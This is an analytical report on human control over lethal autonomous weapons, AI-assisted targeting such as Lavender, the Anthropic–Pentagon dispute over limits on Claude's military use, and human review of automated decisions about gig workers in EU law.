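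None of this amounts to a general duty to keep "control". Pakistan's delegation to the UN talks drew a useful distinction between human judgement and human control, which the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21 describes in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026). Judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the attackers have taken feasible precautions. Control is the ability to carry out that judgement by starting or stopping an attack, or by changing its method or target.

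A commander can exercise judgement even if nobody can stop the munition after launch, by studying the desert, reading the test results and limiting the flight to two hours. A crew that has a working abort button but cannot see the target has some control but little basis for judgement. The American standard therefore suits weapons without a radio link better than a standard that requires control throughout the attack. But Pakistan's idea of control also includes setting a weapon's area, duration and types of target beforehand, so the two standards overlap.

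The directive's review procedure was still in force on 23 September 2026, despite the Pentagon's planned update.

### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties whose protocols restrict arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In 2023 they asked a Group of Governmental Experts to draw up elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty, a political declaration or something else. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, guided its work with a draft known as the rolling text, which he kept revising.

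The group adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September 2026. Under paragraph 25, a lethal autonomous weapon system consists of at least one weapon and technological components "operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and thereby causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

The word "capable" matters because the description depends on what a system can do. In den Bosch put this on record hours before the adoption, according to a UN transcript. The group had considered and rejected definitions based on purpose or main function. The loitering munition can pick out any radar of a given type, so it would seem to qualify even when its crew sends it against one battery they have already identified. Under the American directive, that use could make it semi-autonomous.

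Paragraph 25 also covers people who select a "specific group of targets". In den Bosch explained that this means a group the attackers have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a class of targets and the system finds the members of that class, the system still counts as autonomous. This closely follows the American distinction between a formation of tanks and tanks in general.

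In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari objects to the phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts required the weapon and its components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded equipment that was helpful but not necessary. For example, a missile battery may use data from a military weather station but can fire without it. In den Bosch thought the new phrase meant the same as the old one. Sari doubts this, because in a modern network one sensor may find a target, a separate computer may confirm it and any of several weapons may fire, and the combination can change from one attack to the next.

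Sari argues that paragraph 25, read literally, could cover a sensor or a data-processing program merely because it can contribute to an autonomous attack. States that have joined Additional Protocol I must review new weapons for legality, so they might have to review such equipment as well, which would be a burden. Under the narrower wording, however, an army could have split a weapon's functions among separately purchased parts and argued that no single integrated weapon existed.

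### From the December draft to the adopted report

The 18 December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures that states should take to ensure it. Each measure can be matched to the criteria for control.

| Measure in the December draft | Main criterion | Applied to the loitering munition |
|---|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations | Understanding, and initiative in ordering the attack | An officer judges whether attacking radars in this area would be lawful |
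| Effects that those responsible can anticipate and control, including through limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Understanding; the limits also restrict the machine's initiative | Radars only, for two hours, over one stretch of desert, with one strike |
| No significant change to mission parameters by the system without human intervention | Initiative | The munition can't add lorries to its list of targets |
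| Timely deactivation, or a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | Intervention capacity | A radio link or a timer |
| A defined perimeter, and use only against military objects | Initiative | The munition can't leave the desert or attack a civilian transmitter |

Nothing in the list requires a person to approve each strike. The fourth measure doesn't guarantee that anyone can intervene, because the draft joined the measure's two parts with "and/or". A munition that destroyed itself after two hours would comply even if its crew couldn't stop it when a school bus arrived. The timer would still keep the munition from remaining dangerous indefinitely, as a forgotten minefield can.

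Other paragraphs of the draft dealt more directly with understanding. They said that states should test weapons in realistic simulations, train commanders and operators in the weapons' limitations, provide understandable displays and take steps against automation bias. The draft also said that responsibility can't pass to machines. This rules out one excuse for a responsibility gap but doesn't identify who should be held responsible.

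The December draft replaced "meaningful" with "context-appropriate" to describe how much control people need, but delegations disagreed about what the new term allowed. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that In den Bosch asked them in 2025 whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and attacks a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the weapon begins to act on its own. For example, a commander who confines a munition to empty desert relies on indirect control being allowed.

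The qualifier was later dropped. Hankyoreh 21 gives the wording of the June 2026 draft as "human judgement and control", and In den Bosch described the adopted requirement as "control and human judgment". States including Portugal and Pakistan wanted "human" to come first, because otherwise someone could say that a machine supplied the control without any human involvement. Both wordings require a person to supply the judgement, but under the new one someone could argue that a flight computer keeping a munition inside its search area satisfies "control". That argument was much harder to make under the earlier wording.

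Peace campaigners noticed the broader trend. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event during the group's last week with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title. The ICRC was still calling on states to preserve "meaningful human control" at the Review Conference in November.

### The safeguards that states removed

Hankyoreh 21 compared the published report with the June draft and found that the group had deleted several safeguards. Four of them had also been in the December text:

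- a ban on using an autonomous weapon if its effects can't be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires;
- a clause against manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that can't comply with that law;
- the limit on the number of engagements a weapon may carry out by itself;
- a review of later modifications that affect how a weapon finds, selects or attacks targets.

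The magazine also lists the ban on changing targets or mission parameters without human approval as deleted. What happened to this ban is less clear, because Türkiye was still interpreting a paragraph on mission parameters a few hours before the adoption. Either the group removed the safeguard that evening, or it kept a different version that the magazine doesn't consider equivalent.

The reference to the chain of command lasted longer than most. It was still in the revised draft of 3 September, when Armenia welcomed it, according to the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

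States disagreed most sharply over the deleted ban on weapons with unpredictable effects. Israel wanted to keep only the word "limited". It said that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information available before an attack, but doesn't make a weapon's lawfulness depend on foreseeing its effects. The United States considered the clause redundant because another paragraph already allowed autonomous weapons only if states used them lawfully. Austria replied that the clause had been in the draft for a long time without objection and fully reflected existing law.

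Israel is right that commanders can't foresee everything, but the December version required anticipation only "as required by IHL in the circumstances of their use". A commander who has no idea what a weapon will do can't estimate the expected harm, and so can't judge whether it would be excessive. The American objection is legally stronger, because a general duty to obey the law does cover the same cases. But that duty is less useful to an engineer, who could have used the deleted clause to decide what to test.

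The group also removed a requirement, added to the draft after December, for states to be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain a weapon's operation. Russia, India and Israel complained that terms such as "traceability" and "explainability" were unclear. A delegate from the University of Nottingham then offered definitions. Traceability, for example, meant recording and preserving a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that people could reconstruct them. Türkiye objected that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for it.

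The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August, said that both the ban on unpredictable effects and this requirement must stay. Without records of what the munition detected, investigators might never learn why it struck a bus, or whether the officer, the designer or a faulty sensor was to blame.

A weaker provision on understanding remained. The December draft called on states to ensure that people understood a weapon's capabilities and limitations. On 3 September, In den Bosch explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so under the revised text states would ensure only that the weapon "can be understood". A good manual might meet that standard even if the commander had not read it.

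In den Bosch defended the result as a compromise that no delegation would have chosen alone. Removing the clause on manufacture and transfer, for instance, avoided a choice between "shall", which some states rejected as treaty language, and "should", which might have weakened states' existing duties. At a preparatory meeting the following week, recorded in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still wanted to use the text as the basis for a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) similarly concluded that the report did not reflect all the progress made in the talks but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

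### Whether existing law is enough

Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL". It said these references should not be read as requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, and that a weapon could still act autonomously within mission parameters authorised by a person, including to navigate or protect itself. Türkiye regarded the text as a technical reference and opposed using it as a step towards a binding instrument.

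This reading of the report's legal force is hard to fault, and states that were happier with the text said much the same. France reminded delegates that they had no mandate to negotiate a treaty, and Portugal said that they weren't developing new international law. But if existing law already requires some human control, a text that describes that requirement can still help a commander or a court, even though it creates no duty itself.

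The United States and Russia are among the states that oppose new binding rules because they consider existing law sufficient, Reuters reported in March in a story carried by ThePrint. In September the American delegation wanted the text to distinguish legal principles from other recommendations, and noted that states belong to different treaties. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. It called human control important for complying with the law, but said that each state should decide what form the control takes.

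Russia's claim about reducing harm is plausible in some cases. A munition that recognises a radar more reliably than a tired crew could avoid hitting the building next door. But this doesn't show that existing rules are enough, because a treaty could permit that munition while forbidding its use to search a town for nine hours.

Supporters of a treaty want clearer and more uniform rules. Austria warned that many different national interpretations could undermine the law. Armies could disagree, for example, about what is "feasible". One may consider a radio link feasible on every munition, while another leaves it out because the enemy could jam it. A treaty could settle such questions for both, but it could also settle them badly, since a fixed time limit that suits a munition over farmland might make no sense for a weapon at sea. The December draft avoided this problem by requiring limits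 without setting numbers, which would have left much of the disagreement in place.

Support for negotiations grew during the talks. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the number above 70.

### A ban on autonomous weapons that target people

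The ICRC wants any treaty to go further than the September text. It proposes banning autonomous weapons that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents people. The wording resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines.

ICRC's main argument concerns how quickly a person's legal status can change. A soldier who surrenders, or is too badly wounded to fight, becomes protected at once. ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It adds that criminals and armed groups could acquire such weapons, and that police might adopt them, although human rights law permits police to use force only as a last resort.

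The ICRC would also restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only because of their use or location. For example, an army may carry troops in a civilian bus in the morning, and the same bus may take children home in the afternoon. A weapon that still treated the bus as a target would then attack civilians. The chair's earlier drafts included a restriction of this kind, but the July draft left it out.

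Under these two rules the munition could still attack radars. Allowing this fits the concern about lawfulness, because a military radar doesn't surrender or become a civilian object. It fits less well with the argument from dignity, because the radar's crew may die without anyone having considered them. A state that fully accepted the argument from dignity would also have to object to autonomous attacks on crewed tanks and ships, which the ICRC's proposal allows.

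The proposed ban also has drawbacks. It could outlaw an automated gun guarding a remote base, even if sensors showed only armed attackers approaching. To spare attackers who surrender, the gun would have to recognise surrender reliably in smoke and darkness, including from people who might be unable to raise their hands. When there is time, requiring a human to approve each shot would avoid most of this difficulty, so the ban would disadvantage an army most when attackers arrive faster than guards can respond.

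### The Review Conference of November 2026

The group recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, endorse the elements and decide how the work should continue. The ICRC wanted states to start negotiating a binding instrument in 2027, and Austria warned that another mandate only to deliberate would solve nothing. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a treaty in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

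The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons did not produce a negotiating mandate. The 128 parties could agree only on a minimal outcome (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Jurist attributes the failure to American and Russian opposition (*UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The expert group will go on drafting an instrument until 2028, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun (*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず*, 2026). Whether that instrument should be legally binding depends on what the group recommends.

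The group works by consensus, so the same states can block that recommendation in 2028. On 3 December, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) renewed the call for a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one outside the CCW. Other groups of states banned anti-personnel mines this way in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after failing to get the bans they wanted within the CCW. The UN General Assembly is another possible forum, where a majority is enough. Its resolution 80/57 reaffirms that states must not use any weapon, autonomous or otherwise, that can't comply with humanitarian law, but its resolutions don't bind states in the way a treaty does. Russia calls discussion in other forums counterproductive. Neither Russia nor the United States has joined the mine ban or the cluster munitions ban, so a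 treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way would probably begin without them.

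## Human approval in AI-assisted targeting and armed drones

The deciding criterion in both the UN text and the American directive is whether a machine selects and attacks targets without further human involvement. Targeting software only proposes people or objects to attack. An officer then approves the strike, much as the ride-hailing clerk approves a dismissal.

### From sensor data to an approved strike

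Suppose an army wants to find the enemy fighters in a town of 100,000 adults. The work might go as follows:

1. The army collects phone records, intercepted messages, drone video and satellite images.
2. Software works out which phones, faces and addresses belong to the same person.
3. A model trained on data about known fighters scores everyone else by how closely they resemble those fighters.
4. Officers choose a threshold, and the software lists everyone who scores above it, with the highest scores first.
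5. An analyst checks a name on the list, other staff locate the person and estimate the civilian harm, and a commander approves the attack.
6. A pilot or a missile crew carries it out.

To find objects such as rocket launchers, the software searches images for their shapes instead of scoring people, but the later steps are similar.

The threshold for listing someone as a target matters as much as the human approval. Suppose 2,000 of the town's 100,000 adults are fighters, and the software lists 90% of them along with 1% of everyone else. The list then has 1,800 fighters and 980 civilians, so 35% of the names are wrong. If headquarters wants more targets, officers can lower the threshold, and the software might then list 95% of the fighters and 3% of the civilians. That adds 100 fighters and 1,960 civilians. Now 61% of the names are wrong, but the analyst sees only that the list is longer.

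Such software falls outside most definitions of an autonomous weapon because it doesn't attack anything and a person approves each target. Under the American directive, a missile that a crew fires at an approved target is at most semi-autonomous, even if nobody would have considered attacking that person without the software. The definitions concern the last steps of an attack, but the software influences the earlier choice of whom to attack.

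### Lavender

The best-known example is Lavender, an Israeli system that the journalist Yuval Abraham described in +972 Magazine in April 2024. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza told him that Lavender scored most of Gaza's residents on how similar they were to known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said that at its peak the system had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

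According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names about two weeks into the war, found roughly 90% correct and allowed wide use of the list. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. That check would catch a woman the software had listed by mistake, but it couldn't distinguish a fighter from a policeman or from a man carrying a fighter's old phone.

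If the 90% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were not militants. The time needed to review them all is easy to work out:

- At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours.
- At ten minutes each, they take 370,000 minutes, or about 6,170 hours.

A hundred analysts working ten hours a day could finish the 20-second reviews in about two hours and the ten-minute reviews in just over six days. An army that wanted ten-minute reviews could therefore have done them, with more analyst time and some delay. The extra time would have helped only if the analysts also had evidence from outside the system. This calculation is hypothetical, since the officers didn't say that every name got a 20-second review or that the army attacked everyone on the list.

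The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of the law and military orders.

Part of the officers' account has since gained support. In April 2024 the Guardian reported on a 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University by an Israeli intelligence officer who led AI work in the signals intelligence unit 8200. He described a machine-learning tool that started from known members of a group and ranked other people by their similarity to them, and said the military had used it in Gaza in 2021. His description is hard to reconcile with the denial, unless the military had stopped using such tools or meant something narrow by "identifies".

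The officers had also said the army accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians per strike. The military acknowledged changing its rules of engagement but said it followed the law.

Neither report confirms the 20 seconds or the error rate, for which the anonymous officers are still the only source. The Guardian also published their testimony, but it came from the same six people, so it isn't independent confirmation. Good evidence supports the existence of software that ranks people and the looser limit on civilian deaths. The claims about how carefully analysts checked the names remain allegations, though they are detailed and come from several people with direct experience.

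If the allegation is true, the officers mostly passed on the software's choices. Automation bias may have played a part, but being more sceptical would hardly have helped an officer who had 20 seconds and no other evidence.

### The war with Iran

Fox News reported that the American military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the 2026 war with Iran and said that humans made the final calls. This statement comes from a party to the war and covers only the last part of initiative, since a person can make the final call on a target that software found, ranked and matched to a weapon.

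The AI models in the Pentagon's systems included Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. Claude helped to sort and analyse information in the Maven Smart System, a data platform run by the software company Palantir, according to the South Korean news site inews24, which cites the BBC. The Pentagon stopped using Claude only around the beginning of October, so it was still in the systems during the war, but that doesn't show that it proposed any particular target.

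To judge how well the people who approved strikes understood what they were approving, outsiders would need to know how many targets each person handled per hour and what evidence came with each target. Knowing how often they rejected proposals would also help, though a low rejection rate could result from good software as easily as from careless review.

### Drones that finish an attack alone

In Ukraine, the problem is nearly the opposite, because the pilot of a small attack drone picks the target with some care and then loses contact. The pilot watches video from the drone's camera and steers by radio, but jamming or flying low behind trees or buildings often breaks the link near the target.

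With "terminal guidance", the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the link still works. Software on the drone records what the vehicle looks like, finds it in each new frame of video and steers to keep it in the centre of the picture. The drone can then hit the vehicle without further signals from the pilot.

Autonomous navigation gives drones a large military advantage. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in a report for CSIS on Ukraine's AI-enabled warfare, put the success rate of manually flown drones at 10% to 20% and that of drones with autonomous navigation at 70% to 80%. On average, an army would need five to ten manually flown drones for each hit, but fewer than two with autonomous navigation. The figures are broad wartime estimates, made when neither manufacturers nor military units could run controlled trials.

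A drone travelling at 100 kilometres per hour flies its last 500 metres in 18 seconds. The pilot can't call it off if a bus pulls up beside the vehicle, but a bus has much less time to appear than during the loitering munition's two-hour flight. The pilot has also seen the actual vehicle. In these respects the drone resembles a fire-and-forget missile, and the pilot's decision covers the strike about as well as an artillery crew's decision covers a shell.

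The pilot chooses what the drone attacks only as long as the software stays with the object the pilot marked. If smoke hides the vehicle and the tracker settles on a similar one nearby, the drone attacks something nobody chose. A designer could make the drone crash harmlessly when the match becomes doubtful, but it would then miss some targets it would otherwise have hit. If the designer instead let it search for any vehicle of the right type, the drone would be selecting its own target.

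Some drones may already have found and attacked targets without an operator. In October 2023, New Scientist reported that the Ukrainian company behind the Saker Scout drone said its aircraft had done so on a small scale. The company had a commercial interest in making that claim. Drones that steer themselves through the final stage of an attack, after a human has locked onto the target, are much better documented.

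| Case | Initiative | Understanding | Intervention capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender, as the officers described it | A person approves, but the software chooses the names | Low: little beyond the target's sex | Low: power to refuse, but about 20 seconds to use it |
| Lavender, as the military described it | Analysts choose targets with help from a database | Potentially high, if they verify each one independently | Unclear |
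| AI tools in the Iran war | A person makes the final call, by the military's account | Unknown | Unknown |
| Ukrainian drone with terminal guidance | High: the pilot marks the target | High at the moment of marking, then out of date | None once the link fails |

A rule that required only human approval would allow every case in the table. A rule that required a working abort button until impact would prohibit the Ukrainian drone but might allow Lavender, whose approvers could at least say no. Yet the drone pilot has a much better idea than Lavender's approvers of what the strike will hit.

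### Anthropic's two limits

In the United States, human control over weapons became part of a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose AI model Claude had been used by defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) states that Anthropic's terms for military work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the ones on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

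Its chief executive explained why on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that choose and attack targets with no person in the loop. He accepted that they might one day be critical to national defence but said that the most advanced AI wasn't yet reliable enough to run them, and he offered to work with the Pentagon to improve it. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, vital. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind, since the government can buy records of Americans' movements without a warrant and AI can combine them into a picture of a person's whole life.

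Anthropic's limit on weapons was narrower than a demand for meaningful human control. It would have stopped Claude from replacing the officers who approve targets, but it set no standard for how well those officers did their job. Software that proposed 37,000 targets to officers who had 20 seconds for each would not have taken humans out of the loop entirely.

The Pentagon had said that it did not intend to remove humans from targeting decisions, and Fortune (2026) suggested that the dispute might depend on how each side defined "autonomous" and "surveillance". But the Pentagon also objected on principle to letting a supplier set the limit. On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to compel it to provide Claude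 without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

When the deadline came on 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Huamani (2026) recounts in *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal* that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

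### Two courts and the position now

The law that Hegseth first used defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that Anthropic didn't fit this definition. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had punished it without a fair hearing.

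According to the order, once the military was running Claude, Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts and had no technical means to change the model or shut it down. The usage limits existed only in the contract. The government at first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, then dropped that claim and argued that a future version might be "poisoned". Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it.

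The judge ruled that the government may not punish a company in these ways for arguing about the limits on military AI. She left the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere, so the ruling doesn't settle who should set those limits.

The Pentagon had made a second designation under a different law, and Anthropic challenged that designation in a federal appeals court in Washington. On 3 September, a week after Lin's ruling, the Pentagon's Emil Michael said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) noted that the administration was not entirely united on the matter.

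On 25 September the appeals court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. Lin's ruling stayed in effect because it concerned the first designation and the wider bans.

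The Pentagon has stopped using Claude. It had planned to remove Claude by the end of August, but Claude was built into many systems and the work took longer. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement had no operational impact, according to Stan (2026) in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. Palantir sells the platform in which Claude had run, so Sankar had reason to play down any disruption. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and it was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

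### Who should set the limit

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces. His case is both democratic and practical. Voters elect the president, who commands the military, but not the managers of a technology company. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier also creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of its product.

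"Veto" suggests that someone could interrupt a battle, whereas a contract that rules out one use of a model sets a limit both sides know in advance. The word fits better if a commander must ask the company for permission during an operation. Michael said that Anthropic had proposed something like this in December 2025, when its leaders told him the Pentagon could call in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. A crew with 30 seconds to stop a missile doesn't have time to call a company for an exception. However, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

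The government also argued that it had to be able to trust the supplier, because AI models are too vast and opaque to inspect like hardware. Two of the appeals judges raised similar worries at a hearing in May, and one called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But opacity is also a reason to take the maker's warnings seriously and to keep people in charge of targeting. Replacing Claude with another company's model doesn't remove the opacity, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other model of this kind.

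Anthropic's strongest argument is that it understands its models. In January Amodei wrote to the Pentagon that the company based its limits on its knowledge of the models and how they fail, and was not second-guessing the military's expertise in running operations. A model's maker has tested it in ways that a commander hasn't, but the commander knows the battlefield and has to answer for the strike. The surveillance limit also rested on a judgement about democratic values, where technical knowledge gives a company no special authority.

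The main weakness of limits set by contract is that they bind the military only while it needs that supplier, and both sides accepted that the Pentagon could choose another. The Pentagon's alternative, "all lawful uses", protects only as much as the law does, and neither humanitarian law nor the American directive requires a person to approve each target. Legislation would have the democratic authority that Anthropic lacked, would apply to every supplier and could draw on what the makers know about their models. Until Congress acts, a company that refuses to sell for a use it considers unsafe still gives the public a reason to ask why it refused.

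### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the American military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon intends to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to begin operating by 1 October. A command of this type needs legislation, but according to the memo Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass it. Each service will also set up its own component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

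The plan doesn't change who must approve a strike. The command's mission statement is about building large numbers of affordable unmanned systems quickly, and it sets no standard for human judgement.

The memo is likely to affect human control indirectly. It tells the services to create career fields for robotics, which could teach overseers more about how their drones fail than a short course would. A single headquarters could also set the same limits on time, area and targets for every unit. But cheap drones are meant to be used in large numbers. If the number of drones grows faster than the number of trained people, each person will have less time for each strike, and commanders will have more reason to let the drones choose their own targets.

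## Human involvement in automated decisions about workers

Ride-hailing platforms practise algorithmic management, the use of software to hire, schedule, rate, discipline or dismiss workers. Companies now manage cleaners, carers and translators this way as well as drivers, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps. Lawmakers in Europe and California have tried to define how much a person must contribute to automated decisions about workers, and courts have begun to check whether companies' reviewers contribute that much.

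### From a trip to a closed account

Suppose a flood closes the main road, and a driver's usual 8 km route becomes a 14 km trip. The app records the route and the fare, and the software compares them with his other trips, cancellations and ratings. It gives him a fraud score of 96. This is above the threshold of 95 that a manager set months ago, so his name goes to a clerk, who confirms the flag. The software then closes his account and sends him a message about "fraudulent activity".

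The manager needs control over the software, which includes knowing what it measures and being able to change its threshold or overrule its decisions. The driver wants control over his own work and what happens to him. For the driver, initiative means choosing which rides to take and being able to start a review. Understanding means knowing why the company closed his account, and intervention capacity means being able to get that decision stopped or reversed.

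Simet and Bacciarelli describe Human Rights Watch's research across a dozen countries, in which drivers said they accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. These drivers had lost some control over their work before anyone tried to dismiss them, so a careful reviewer of dismissals would not have helped.

### When a decision is "solely" automated

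The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. This right has exceptions, for example when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the company must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

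The article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that it arguably doesn't apply if a bank employee refuses a loan on an algorithm's recommendation. By that reading, the ride-hailing company could avoid the ban by paying an employee to approve automated decisions without reviewing them. The European data protection authorities try to prevent this in their guidelines, which say that human involvement can't be merely symbolic and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

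In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it even harder to avoid the rules on automated decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman's creditworthiness, and a bank had then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, the woman might have had no way to learn how SCHUFA calculated her score, because SCHUFA would have owed her no explanation and the bank wouldn't have had the information.

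The ruling could also apply when a clerk almost always follows the fraud score. But SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, and a court might rule differently when the software and the clerk belong to the same company.

### The Uber drivers in Amsterdam

Four drivers in the UK and Portugal lost their Uber accounts because of alleged fraud and sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. The App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU), a British trade union, supported them.

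Uber said its software, which applied dozens of rules, only detected possible fraud, and that staff on its operational risk team then investigated. It said internal protocols required staff to consider facts beyond the software's output, and that two employees had to agree before the company closed an account. In March 2021 the district court accepted this explanation and found meaningful human involvement, according to the Dutch law firm De Clercq.

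This looked much better than the clerk's twenty seconds with a name and a score, but on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the ruling for three of the four drivers. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber hadn't shown how the reviewers influenced these decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team in Kraków had spoken to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account permanently. The court concluded that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted by the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court, 2023). The decisions were therefore solely automated, and Uber had broken Article 22.

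The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account. The court thought this made it plausible that a person had really intervened.

An interview is reasonable evidence of human involvement, because it lets a driver mention things the software doesn't record, such as a flood. But it isn't proof, since an interviewer could read out a script and ignore the answers. Nor is it necessary, since a reviewer could make a real decision by checking the trip records carefully. More importantly, the ruling required Uber to produce the evidence. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) observes that outsiders can almost never prove whether a human made a decision. The three drivers won because Uber couldn't show that its reviewers had done more than approve what the software proposed.

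In a later case, the Dutch data protection authority found no human involvement at all. On 17 August 2026 it fined Uber €824.99 million over incidents between 2018 and 2022, after complaints from 171 French drivers. Sterling reported for Reuters, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that Uber's systems had temporarily blocked drivers suspected of offences such as taking needless detours to raise the fare. The authority also found that the software had blocked drivers with low customer ratings, some of them permanently. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, described a "complete absence of human intervention".

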